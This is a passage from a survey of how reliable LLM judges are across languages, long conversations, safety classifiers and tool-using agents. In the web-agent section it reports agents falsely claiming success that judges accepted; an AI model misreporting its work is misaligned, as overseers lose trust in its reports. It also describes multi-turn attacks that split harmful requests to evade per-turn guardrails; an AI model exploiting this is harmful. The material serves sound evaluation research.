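Native raters are hard to find for many languages, so some researchers test consistency instead. They give a judge the same content in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. This requires translations but no human ratings.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks, including reading comprehension, maths and summarising, that together covered 25 languages. The judges always graded the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always "correct". Fu and Liu measured each judge's consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, treating the judge's verdicts in each language as a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from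 1 to 5.

Such low values partly reflect the design, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every verdict is the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers, and its kappa was only 0.14, but the formula for kappa implies that its verdicts in two languages still matched about 96% of the time on average. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, although its verdicts there matched only about 79% of the time. Because the test contained no wrong answers, it can't show whether GPT-3.5 judged answers reliably or would have accepted anything.

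Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions in 23 languages and pairing each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They tested GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only the probabilities of possible verdicts.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa across 23 languages |
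|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

GPT-6.1 has nearly solved this task. The improvement since 2025 is hard to measure exactly because the tasks and the mix of right and wrong answers differ, but a kappa of 0.95 leaves little inconsistency. This does not show that GPT-6.1 can grade every kind of response in these languages. A model that knows the answer to a multiple-choice question can recognise it in Welsh or Yoruba without being able to tell whether a Yoruba paragraph reads well. GPT-6.1's correlation with human ratings of open-ended responses was only 0.30.

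The cheaper judges were less consistent across languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time in Albanian but 77.5% in Yoruba, although the dataset classes both as low-resource. In low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were wrong where its English verdict had been right, and 1.4% were right where its English verdict had been wrong. Most of the new errors were wrong answers that Jev had rejected in English but now accepted. These made up about one in six of all the wrong answers. Qwen more often rejected right answers that it had accepted in English. Jev would therefore tend to overstate a model's accuracy in a language like Yoruba, and Qwen would tend to understate it.

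Safety verdicts are harder to keep stable because people can reasonably disagree about what is safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 about violence and similar harms. They used Google Translate to put the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six LLM judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria, including whether the answer was safe, whether it gave warnings and whether it was culturally sensitive.

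There were no human labels, so the results show only whether the judges were consistent across languages. GPT-4o-mini, judging advice it had written, gave every response the same safety verdict in all six languages, so it reached 100% agreement without distinguishing between any of the responses. Claude Haiku 4.5 did distinguish between responses, and its safety verdicts in different languages matched 80% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58. On violence, alpha for safety ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 across the judges. Cultural sensitivity was the least stable criterion overall.

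Alpha, which measures agreement between the six judges, was about zero for the safety of financial advice in every language, including English, so the judges seem not to share an idea of what makes such advice safe. Translation can't be the main reason, but it may matter more for violence, where alpha for safety was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Machine translation could have changed the tone of some responses, and a different verdict on those would sometimes be right.

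### When rankings survive

A developer choosing between models needs their order more than their exact scores. Researchers often compare two orders with Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both lists put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites.

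Watts and colleagues built one leaderboard from the human verdicts and another from GPT-4's for each language. With pairwise comparisons, the average tau was 0.76, which means that the two leaderboards disagreed on the order of 12% of model pairs, or about 11 of the 91 pairs among 14 models. With ratings of single answers, tau was 0.65. Leaderboards can agree even when individual verdicts often differ, most clearly in Marathi, where GPT-4's agreement with people on individual comparisons was among the lowest of the ten languages but tau was 0.82.

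This is good evidence that a judge can be useful in a language where many of its individual verdicts are wrong. If the errors affect all models about equally, they largely cancel when a leaderboard averages over many answers. The models were also easier to rank because they ranged from Llama 2 7B, which could barely write some of these languages, to GPT-4o. A developer comparing two good models would face a much smaller gap in quality.

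Errors that favour a particular model don't cancel out. GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people did, the largest rise among 11 models. Rankings also didn't hold equally well everywhere. For Bengali, tau was 0.66 with pairwise comparisons and 0.43 with single ratings.

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) tested whether a judge ranks models in the same order in different languages. They had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same instructions and the same mix of industries and problems. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that, because only the language had changed, a change in the ranking would point to the judge as the cause.

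The paper reports stable rankings across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian for grammar, readability and fluency, with a tau of at least 0.70 between languages. For coherence, tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The paper concludes that judges can't be trusted to assess coherence in a new language without local calibration.

The paper's table of average scores does not fit the coherence result. The six models rank in nearly the same order there in all three languages. The top two swap places or tie, with scores between 2.97 and 2.99, and the bottom two swap in Hungarian. Those averages give a tau of about 0.8. Either Chung and Freienthal calculated tau from something else, or one set of figures is wrong.

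The averages do differ widely between languages on another measure, how well the judge could work out a conversation's original settings from its text. Claude Sonnet 4's conversations scored 0.36 on this in Finnish and 0.75 in Hungarian. But the models wrote new text in each language, and identical instructions don't guarantee equally good conversations. Chung and Freienthal accept that they can't fully rule out real differences in quality. The only human ratings are of 100 Estonian conversations, so they can't show whether the Finnish and Hungarian conversations differed in quality.

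### Why verdicts differ between languages

The most obvious explanation is that judges know some languages badly. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven judges, including GPT-5.1, could pick the right answer from two options in 15 languages. Average accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guessing. Judges also did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, even though Italian has less text online, so similarity to English may matter as well as the amount of training data.

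Zhou and colleagues also tested whether judges simply favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and earlier work had shown that judges prefer answers with low perplexity. When one answer was in English and the other in a different language, most judges tended to pick the English one. Perplexity explained some of this, but its correlation with one judge's preferences was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, that judge was still more likely to pick an English answer when the other was in Chinese.

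Fu and Liu found no clear benefit from larger models or more multilingual training, though both should help if poor language skills are the problem. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, was no more consistent than general models. This is a weak test, because the five models differed in many other ways, and GPT-6.1's later results show that at least some newer models are far more consistent when checking answers.

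Missing cultural knowledge is a better-supported explanation. When Watts and colleagues moved from ordinary to cultural prompts, people's agreement with one another on single answers hardly changed (0.49 to 0.47), but GPT-4's agreement with them fell from 0.37 to 0.24. If the cultural answers had just been harder to rate, people's agreement should have fallen by more. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern across subjects. The gaps between English and other languages were smallest in mathematics and engineering, and some of the largest were in psychology, business and economics. Cantonese annotators in Vij and colleagues' exercise also complained that the judge's ratings did not reflect the regional context.

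Researchers often mention score inflation too, although it describes an error more than it explains one. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when human raters disagreed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. The Indian and Igbo results fit this pattern. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages scored 100 tutoring responses, and on most criteria they gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. Lowering every judge's scores in African languages would therefore have made GPT-5.2's scores less accurate.

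The language of the judge's instructions seems to matter little, so translating them is unlikely to fix a judge that does badly in a language. When a native speaker translated Chung and Freienthal's instructions into Estonian, scores changed by less than 0.05. Liu and colleagues found that Jev's accuracy in checking answers was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with instructions in the language of the answer.

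### Why a panel of judges doesn't replace native raters

If native raters are scarce, researchers can use several LLM judges and trust them when they agree, provided the judges' errors are independent. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 42 judges, 15 of them separate models and the rest retrained or adjusted versions. Their most informative data come from the Indian-language ratings that Watts and colleagues collected, because three people rated each answer. Five judges scored 1,182 of these answers in eight languages. The first three columns of the table give average correlations between pairs of raters.

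| Criterion | Judge and judge | Judge and person | Person and person | Unlimited judges and one person | Two people and a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The judges' agreement with people was 58% of the agreement between people on language quality, 66% on hallucinations, and 88% on task quality, which had more checkable requirements. On language quality, the judges agreed with one another exactly as much as people did, so a team that looked only at the judges would have missed the problem.

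The last two columns follow from the others. If the judges are interchangeable, the average score of $k$ judges has this correlation with one person's scores:

$$r_k = \frac{r_{JP}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ} + (1 - r_{JJ})/k}}$$

Here $r_{JP}$ is the correlation between a judge and a person, and $r_{JJ}$ is the correlation between two judges. Adding judges shrinks the second term under the square root, which is the noise that averaging removes, but it doesn't change $r_{JJ}$, which includes any errors the judges share. On language quality, even an unlimited number of such judges would predict a native speaker's ratings less well (0.35) than two other native speakers do (0.43). On task quality, the judges would do slightly better than the two native speakers.

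Mukherjee and colleagues found a larger gap on a set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When choosing between two answers, the automated judges agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.45 but with people at only 0.13. Training three open models on human ratings made them use more of the scale, but their correlation with people's ratings rose only from 0.08 to about 0.13. Neither dataset includes English, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the languages. The better result on task quality suggests that much of it depends on how subjective the criterion is.

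Agreement between runs of the same judge is even weaker evidence. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge marked and classified passages in AI-written stories for five African communities. In Hausa, the passages it marked in separate runs overlapped with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Compared with the passages people marked, its F1 was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 with credit for partial overlap. People also agreed with one another less than the judge's runs did, so some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the task.

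High agreement can also come from judges that never read the language being tested. *M-GATE* (2026) has models translate English text into another language and back, then asks several judges to compare the two English versions. The judges' alpha was 0.90 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 0.67 for German. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on a judge's Dzongkha, but the 0.90 doesn't measure how well those judges would grade Dzongkha text. Despite the higher alpha, the judges gave identical scores less often for Dzongkha (68% of pairs of scores) than for German (77%).

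A first check with native speakers can be small. Chung and Freienthal recommend about 100 expert-rated examples in the target language before anyone relies on a judge there. That would be enough to expose a judge like the one in Hausa, but not to measure agreement precisely. A judge that matched native raters on 80 of 100 items could plausibly have a true agreement rate from 71% to 87%.

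## Do graders tested on short exchanges work on long conversations?

A native speaker can check 100 short answers in an afternoon. Checking 100 long conversations takes far longer in any language, and researchers have mostly validated graders on single answers or on very short exchanges, such as MT-Bench's two turns. (A turn here is a user's message and the reply to it.)

Grading a long conversation is a different task from grading a short exchange. Whether a reply is right may depend on a fact mentioned twenty turns earlier. An early mistake can undermine later replies that are correct when read alone, and a series of individually harmless answers can be dangerous in combination.

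### The last reply, each reply or the whole conversation

Suppose a customer tells a train company's chatbot that she is deaf and wants a refund for a cancelled train. The chatbot correctly confirms that she can get one. She asks how to claim it, and the chatbot gives her the phone number of the refunds office. She then asks how long the money will take, and the chatbot correctly tells her five working days.

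Suppose a customer who wants to make a claim gets three replies, one of which gives a phone number that is no use to her. A grader that scores only the last reply passes it. A grader that scores each reply separately, without the earlier messages, passes all three. If it sees the earlier messages, it passes two and fails the one with the phone number. A grader of the whole conversation should fail it, because the customer still has no way to claim. Good agreement with people on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the others, and researchers have long tested them separately. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, tested single turns and whole dialogues separately.

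Adding up verdicts on single turns creates another problem. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of good replies, and a developer fails any conversation that contains a flagged reply. If the errors are independent, a faultless conversation of $n$ turns fails with probability

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

If a grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable turns and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one turn in about 10% of two-turn conversations and 87% of forty-turn conversations. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would probably be lower, but a false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a two-turn validation can still ruin a score for long conversations.

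Even single turns can be hard to label. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, an LLM judge matched the people 93% of the time when it chose between two labels, but 63% of the time when it used a rating scale.

### MultiChallenge

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five. Each ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. To pass, the model may have to obey an instruction from the first turn, use a detail the user mentioned earlier, return to the right version of a document or avoid contradicting itself. In one conversation, the user mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy while choosing a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes.

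LLM judges given the full conversation and the criteria for passing agreed with human raters on only about 37% of replies. The people who prepared each conversation then wrote a yes-or-no question that a judge could answer from the last reply alone, such as whether any recipe in it contains nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 94%.

The 37% agreement is lower than a judge would get by failing every reply. Human raters failed about 77% of the replies, because the benchmark includes only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed, so such a judge would have agreed with them 77% of the time. To agree only 37% of the time, the judges must have passed at least half of the replies that the raters failed. The 94% agreement is well above the 77% baseline and corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83.

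But the improvement doesn't show that a judge can grade a conversation. Whoever wrote the question had already found the relevant detail and worked out what it required, so the judge only had to check one short text. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also left out conversations whose questions were too hard for the models of the time. The method suits a fixed test, but a company can't apply it to live conversations unless someone reads each one first. Preparing one test conversation took a trained person 74 minutes on average, even with a machine-written draft. Newer judges may do much better with the full conversation, since this experiment used GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o passed only about 13% of the test.

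Agreement with the item-specific questions was between 92% and 95% in all four categories. The paper breaks down the scores of the models under test by number of turns, with no clear trend, but does not do the same for agreement. The conversations average just 1,200 words. *NC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar 95% agreement on a narrow pass-or-fail decision about the last reply, based on 60 examples and one annotator.

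### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, also relies on written criteria. Its grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether a chatbot's reply meets each one. To check the grader, physicians also judged whether replies met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. Usually two physicians judged each combination, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

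GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which averages how accurately a grader identifies the criteria a reply meets and the ones it doesn't. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another grader, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. The graders were therefore roughly level with physicians, but the comparison depends on the sample. On 52 of the cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that graders scored lower than physicians, at about 0.67 compared with 0.73.

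Two graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still produce quite different scores. When Gemma graded the model gpt-oss-120b, the score was 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI published using GPT-4.1. It was 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard questions but 6.4 points lower on a set of consensus criteria. Differences between the runs may explain part of these gaps, but no single correction would remove them because they go in both directions.

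The figures for GPT-4.1 and Gemma pool conversations of all lengths. Borgohain and Mariathas tested many possible reasons for physicians' disagreement, including the criterion, the medical specialty and the length of the reply, but not the number of turns. They found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, though it explained only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Some longer conversations might therefore be easier to grade, if the extra turns supply the missing information.

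### Judges that read the whole conversation

The best evidence that an LLM judge can grade a whole conversation comes from VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its developer, the mental health company Spring Health, got poor results at first. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that the judge matched clinicians on 41% to 60% of 75 conversations, depending on the aspect of safety. The judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. The company then narrowed the judge's questions and arranged them in a fixed flow, which *VERA-MH* (2026) credits for much of the later improvement.

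*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised version on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians from the company rated each conversation, and their ratings agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, using the same form, agreed with their consensus at 0.81. Unlike the MultiChallenge judges, GPT-4o had to find the relevant passages itself. The form's 30 specific items probably helped, but the same items apply to every conversation, so nobody has to write new ones.

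The result is weaker for the most serious cases. Four judge models identified between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians also varied by chatbot, from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o to 0.71 for Gemini 3, although each group had only 30 conversations. In practice ratings, clinicians appeared less consistent on chatbots with longer, more complicated replies. Bentley and colleagues capped conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep the clinicians' rating time manageable, and did not break down agreement by length.

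Automated graders seem to do worse on broad questions about a whole conversation. In *StoryMI* (2026), their ratings of therapy dialogues correlated with human ratings at 0.36 for progress and 0.33 for depth. For coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapeutic method, the correlations were below 0.10. Noisy human ratings can't explain the low correlation for adherence, because the human raters agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.79.

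Judges also have trouble following an event across turns. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) had people and LLM judges count how many turns an agent needed to recover from an error. The judges often gave values below one, although a recovery takes at least one turn by definition. People found the task hard too, and their counts sometimes differed widely.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can trace a flaw in a conversation to the turn where it occurs. The researchers generated pairs of conversations and planted a flaw, such as forgetting an earlier instruction, in one turn of one conversation. A judge gets credit only if it names the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Weaker judges tended to label too many flaws as evasion. The ranking of 21 judges was mostly stable, but GPT-5.5 came second when it had written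 the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had. The test measures whether judges find planted flaws, not whether they agree with people about real conversations. For the human check, the researchers read 120 pairs and rejected 17.

### Does length itself make judges worse?

No published study seems to measure how a judge's agreement with people changes between, say, 5, 20 and 50 turns. Tests on long texts give some idea of what to expect. *LongRM* (2025) reports that most reward models did well on texts under 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 4,000 tokens, every model tested scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, when choosing the better of two answers.

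Stronger judges have since overcome much of this. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored about 81% on the same benchmark from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small judge, Kev-4B, began at 78%, lost about 20 points by 8,000 tokens and ended at 44%, though the longest group had only nine items. At 4,000 tokens, the difference between the two judges was within the margin of error. A developer who validated them only at that length might reasonably choose Kev-4B because it is cheaper, then use it on longer conversations where it does no better than chance.

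The position of the evidence also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three recent models on questions about long texts, and all three were least accurate when the key sentence was near the middle. If grading works the same way, a judge could easily miss an allergy that a user mentions once, halfway through a conversation. However, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the relationship between length and accuracy depended on the dataset, and some judges did better on longer texts.

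### Safety classifiers and harm spread over turns

Someone who wants forbidden instructions can split the request into questions that look innocent one at a time. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition of such cases. The conversation as a whole violates the policy, and its turns $t_1, \dots, t_n$ satisfy

$$\max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \geq \theta$$

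Here $g$ is a risk score for a single turn by itself, $G$ is a score that also accounts for the earlier turns, and $\tau$ and $\theta$ are the alarm thresholds. A classifier that scores one turn at a time misses all of these conversations by definition, however accurate it is on single messages.

Giving a classifier the full conversation makes detection possible, but results vary greatly. Mishra and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful conversation a higher risk score than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). On machine-written conversations, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored almost 1. On conversations with human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695. Even the 0.997 may overstate how well Qwen3Guard detects harm, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections,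 and a classifier could partly be recognising the collection.

An earlier benchmark, CoSafe, has a cruder flaw. It tests whether a classifier can tell gradual attacks from direct ones, but all the gradual attacks have three user messages and all the direct ones have one, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect score.

*PsychoPass* (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 caught 24% of the six-turn conversations it should have flagged. With the last two turns removed, it caught 9%, though some of the harm may have appeared only in those turns. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) used 60 pairs of dialogues that end with the same message, where the earlier turns show whether the speaker endorses a harmful view or is only reporting or opposing it. Detectors that received the full dialogue classified both dialogues correctly in at most 3% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin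 for each dialogue. The researchers assigned the labels themselves and call the test exploratory, but it suggests that the detectors relied mostly on the last message.

Some researchers have a classifier label every message to find out when a chatbot becomes less safe. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) follows conversations to message 101 and reports that safe replies became less common as the conversations went on. Attributing all of that decline to the chatbots requires assuming that the classifier is as accurate at message 101 as at message 1.

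### Simulated users

Many tests of long conversations use a second language model to play the user, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. The result then depends on the simulated user as much as on the grader. If the simulated user behaves differently from real users, the developer will get the wrong success rate even if the grader scores every conversation correctly.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It looked better with most of the general-purpose simulators than it did with people. Simulated customers gave more information at once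 and complained less. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%.

The study also compared automated graders' ratings with those of its participants. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than participants did, by about 55% of the rating scale, but rated its task completion slightly lower. τ-bench's own grader, which is code that checks the final state of a database, also disagreed with participants. They said the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that this grader marked as failures. Some participants may have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database, but customer satisfaction and database accuracy are clearly different measures.

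Better instructions may not fix the simulators. A prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more humanlike, but lowered its overall resemblance to real users from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated users made the agent look too weak on hard tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Switching the model that simulated the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

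*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for maths tutoring and document writing. When the researchers gave simulators a profile of the user's background and writing style, the simulators' ratings of the assistants correlated at 0.7 with human ratings. Simulators may be more useful for comparing assistants in such tasks than for estimating how often an agent will succeed with real customers.

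Long simulated conversations may be especially unrealistic. In *DialogueForge* (2025), simulated dialogues passed as human less often when they grew from six to twelve turns, though an LLM judged whether they passed. The clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations gave the simulated users' communication an average of only 2.9 out of 5 for realism. The VERA-MH judge agreed with clinicians about as well on less realistic conversations as on more realistic ones, which is mildly reassuring, but none of the conversations involved a real person in distress.

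Validating the grader on both kinds of conversation is a more direct check. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had five annotators and the judge o4-mini count behaviours such as self-contradiction in 36 human and simulated conversations averaging 30 turns. The judge's counts correlated with the annotators' counts about as well as the annotators' counts correlated with one another.

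## Can graders judge agents that use tools?

The result of an agent's work often lies outside its conversation. If a traveller asks an airline's agent to change a flight, success depends on the booking in the airline's database. The agent's closing message can be wrong about that booking, so τ-bench's own grader checks the database.

Many tasks have no such check, so developers use LLM judges. These usually read the agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps, tool calls and results, but can still be misled. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a shop page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge passed that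 attempt too.

### What each grader examines

Graders of agents differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Grader | What it examines | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Software test or fixed rule | The final files, database or answer, against conditions written in advance | Rejects a valid solution that the author didn't foresee, or passes a fault that the author didn't test for |
| LLM judge of the final answer | The agent's closing message | Accepts a false report |
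| LLM judge of the trajectory | The agent's steps, tool results and often its reasoning | Trusts the agent's reasoning, or misses an effect that the agent never looked at |
| LLM judge with tools | The trajectory, plus any files, pages or records the judge opens | Looks in the wrong place or misreads what it finds |

More evidence helps only if the judge uses it. In another example from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the shopping cart, reported that it had done so, and stopped. The judge, GPT-4o, concluded that the agent had bought the cereal, even though the agent's final message alone showed that it had not.

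### Web agents

Lù and colleagues collected records of 1,302 attempts at 351 tasks by agents built on four language models. The tasks ranged from shopping to updating records in business software. Six experts labelled whether each attempt had succeeded, whether it had risked unintended side effects and whether the agent had repeated actions without making progress. When two experts labelled the same attempt, they agreed on whether it had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

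The study compares the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the benchmarks' own rules with these labels. Its main measure is precision, which is the share of attempts that really succeeded among those the grader passed. The table also gives sensitivity, which here is the share of successful attempts that the grader passed.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
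| GPT-4o, given the final page's structure as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, given the final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures. If developers used one of these judges to select successful attempts as training data, the agent would learn from those failures too.

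Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed. On the three benchmarks with detailed results, most agents succeeded between 9% and 55% of the time, according to the experts. If 30% of all attempts succeeded, GPT-4o's figures imply that it marked about 15% of the failed attempts as successes. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 93% for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, but 37% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. The same judge could therefore have much higher precision with a newer, more successful agent, unless that agent's failures are also harder to spot.

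The rules made the opposite mistake and missed 44% of the successes. One task in the WebArena benchmark asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejects a full sentence that gives the same answer. An earlier study validated judges against WebArena's rules and found that the best judge matched them 80.6% of the time. Some of that judge's apparent errors were probably correct verdicts.

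Neither the rules nor the judge ranked the agents reliably. These are the success rates on WebArena:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen, but both automated graders ranked Qwen higher. The judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, so its errors didn't cancel out in the comparison. WebArena supplied only 100 tasks, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

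Showing the judge more of the final page made little difference. GPT-4o mini's precision on task success was 60.7% with no view of the page, 64.5% with a screenshot and 62.1% with both a screenshot and the page's structure. It was far worse at spotting side effects, such as buying products the user hadn't asked for. The experts agreed with only about 7% of its side-effect flags. A developer who validated this judge on task success would have learned almost nothing about whether it could detect side effects.

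### Plans made of tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill on a larger scale. It uses 3,808 generated business workflows, each with 8 to 19 available tools, and the correct plan uses two to five of them. Five language models wrote plans, which are ordered lists of tool calls with their inputs. Six LLM judges then scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: the choice of tools, the inputs, the order of the steps and whether the plan covers the whole request. The plans were never run, so the results don't show whether a judge would notice a wrong entry in a database.

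A program that had the correct plan scored the same criteria. If $p$ is the program's score and $\ell$ the judge's, their alignment is

$$100 \times \text{average of } (1 - |p - \ell|)$$

Alignment fell as the requests became vaguer. The paper reports that on the vaguest requests, all six judges, whatever their size, converged on 77–82% when they didn't see the correct plan. The full results range more widely, from 69% on plans by the weakest model to 85% on plans by Llama 3.3 70B, but the six judges were within about four points of one another on plans by any one model.

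A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score. If the plans averaged 0.8, it would reach 80% without reading them, so an alignment of 80% does not mean that a judge gets 80% of its verdicts right. The judges' instructions made full marks the default, which Verma and colleagues give as one reason for the convergence. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by four to six points on plans by the two weakest models and by at most one point on the rest. Combining all six judges did no better than using the best one.

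Showing a judge the correct plan helped some judges and hurt others. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.9 points on average and GPT-5.4 lost 1.5. The paper attributes these losses to the judges penalising workable plans whose steps came in a different order, but the scoring program penalises those plans too. In a separate test on the vaguest requests, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% with no reference plan and 78.9% with one, even when the reference came from a different task. The presence of a reference seems to have affected Gemini's alignment more than its content did.

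The program is also an imperfect standard. One person checked 120 of the hardest cases and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores. Agreement was only 82.5% on the scores for inputs, where the program marked down harmless extras. Among judges that saw the correct plan, QwQ-32B was closest to the program but only fourth closest to the person. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the program could therefore lead to a different choice than using people's scores.

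### Letting the judge inspect the result

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measure how much a judge gains from tools. Their 155 tasks and 516 trajectories cover web search, work with files and databases, and editing office documents. For files, databases and documents, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let the judge open it. For search tasks, the judge could browse the web. The main measure is F1, which combines precision and sensitivity:

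$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

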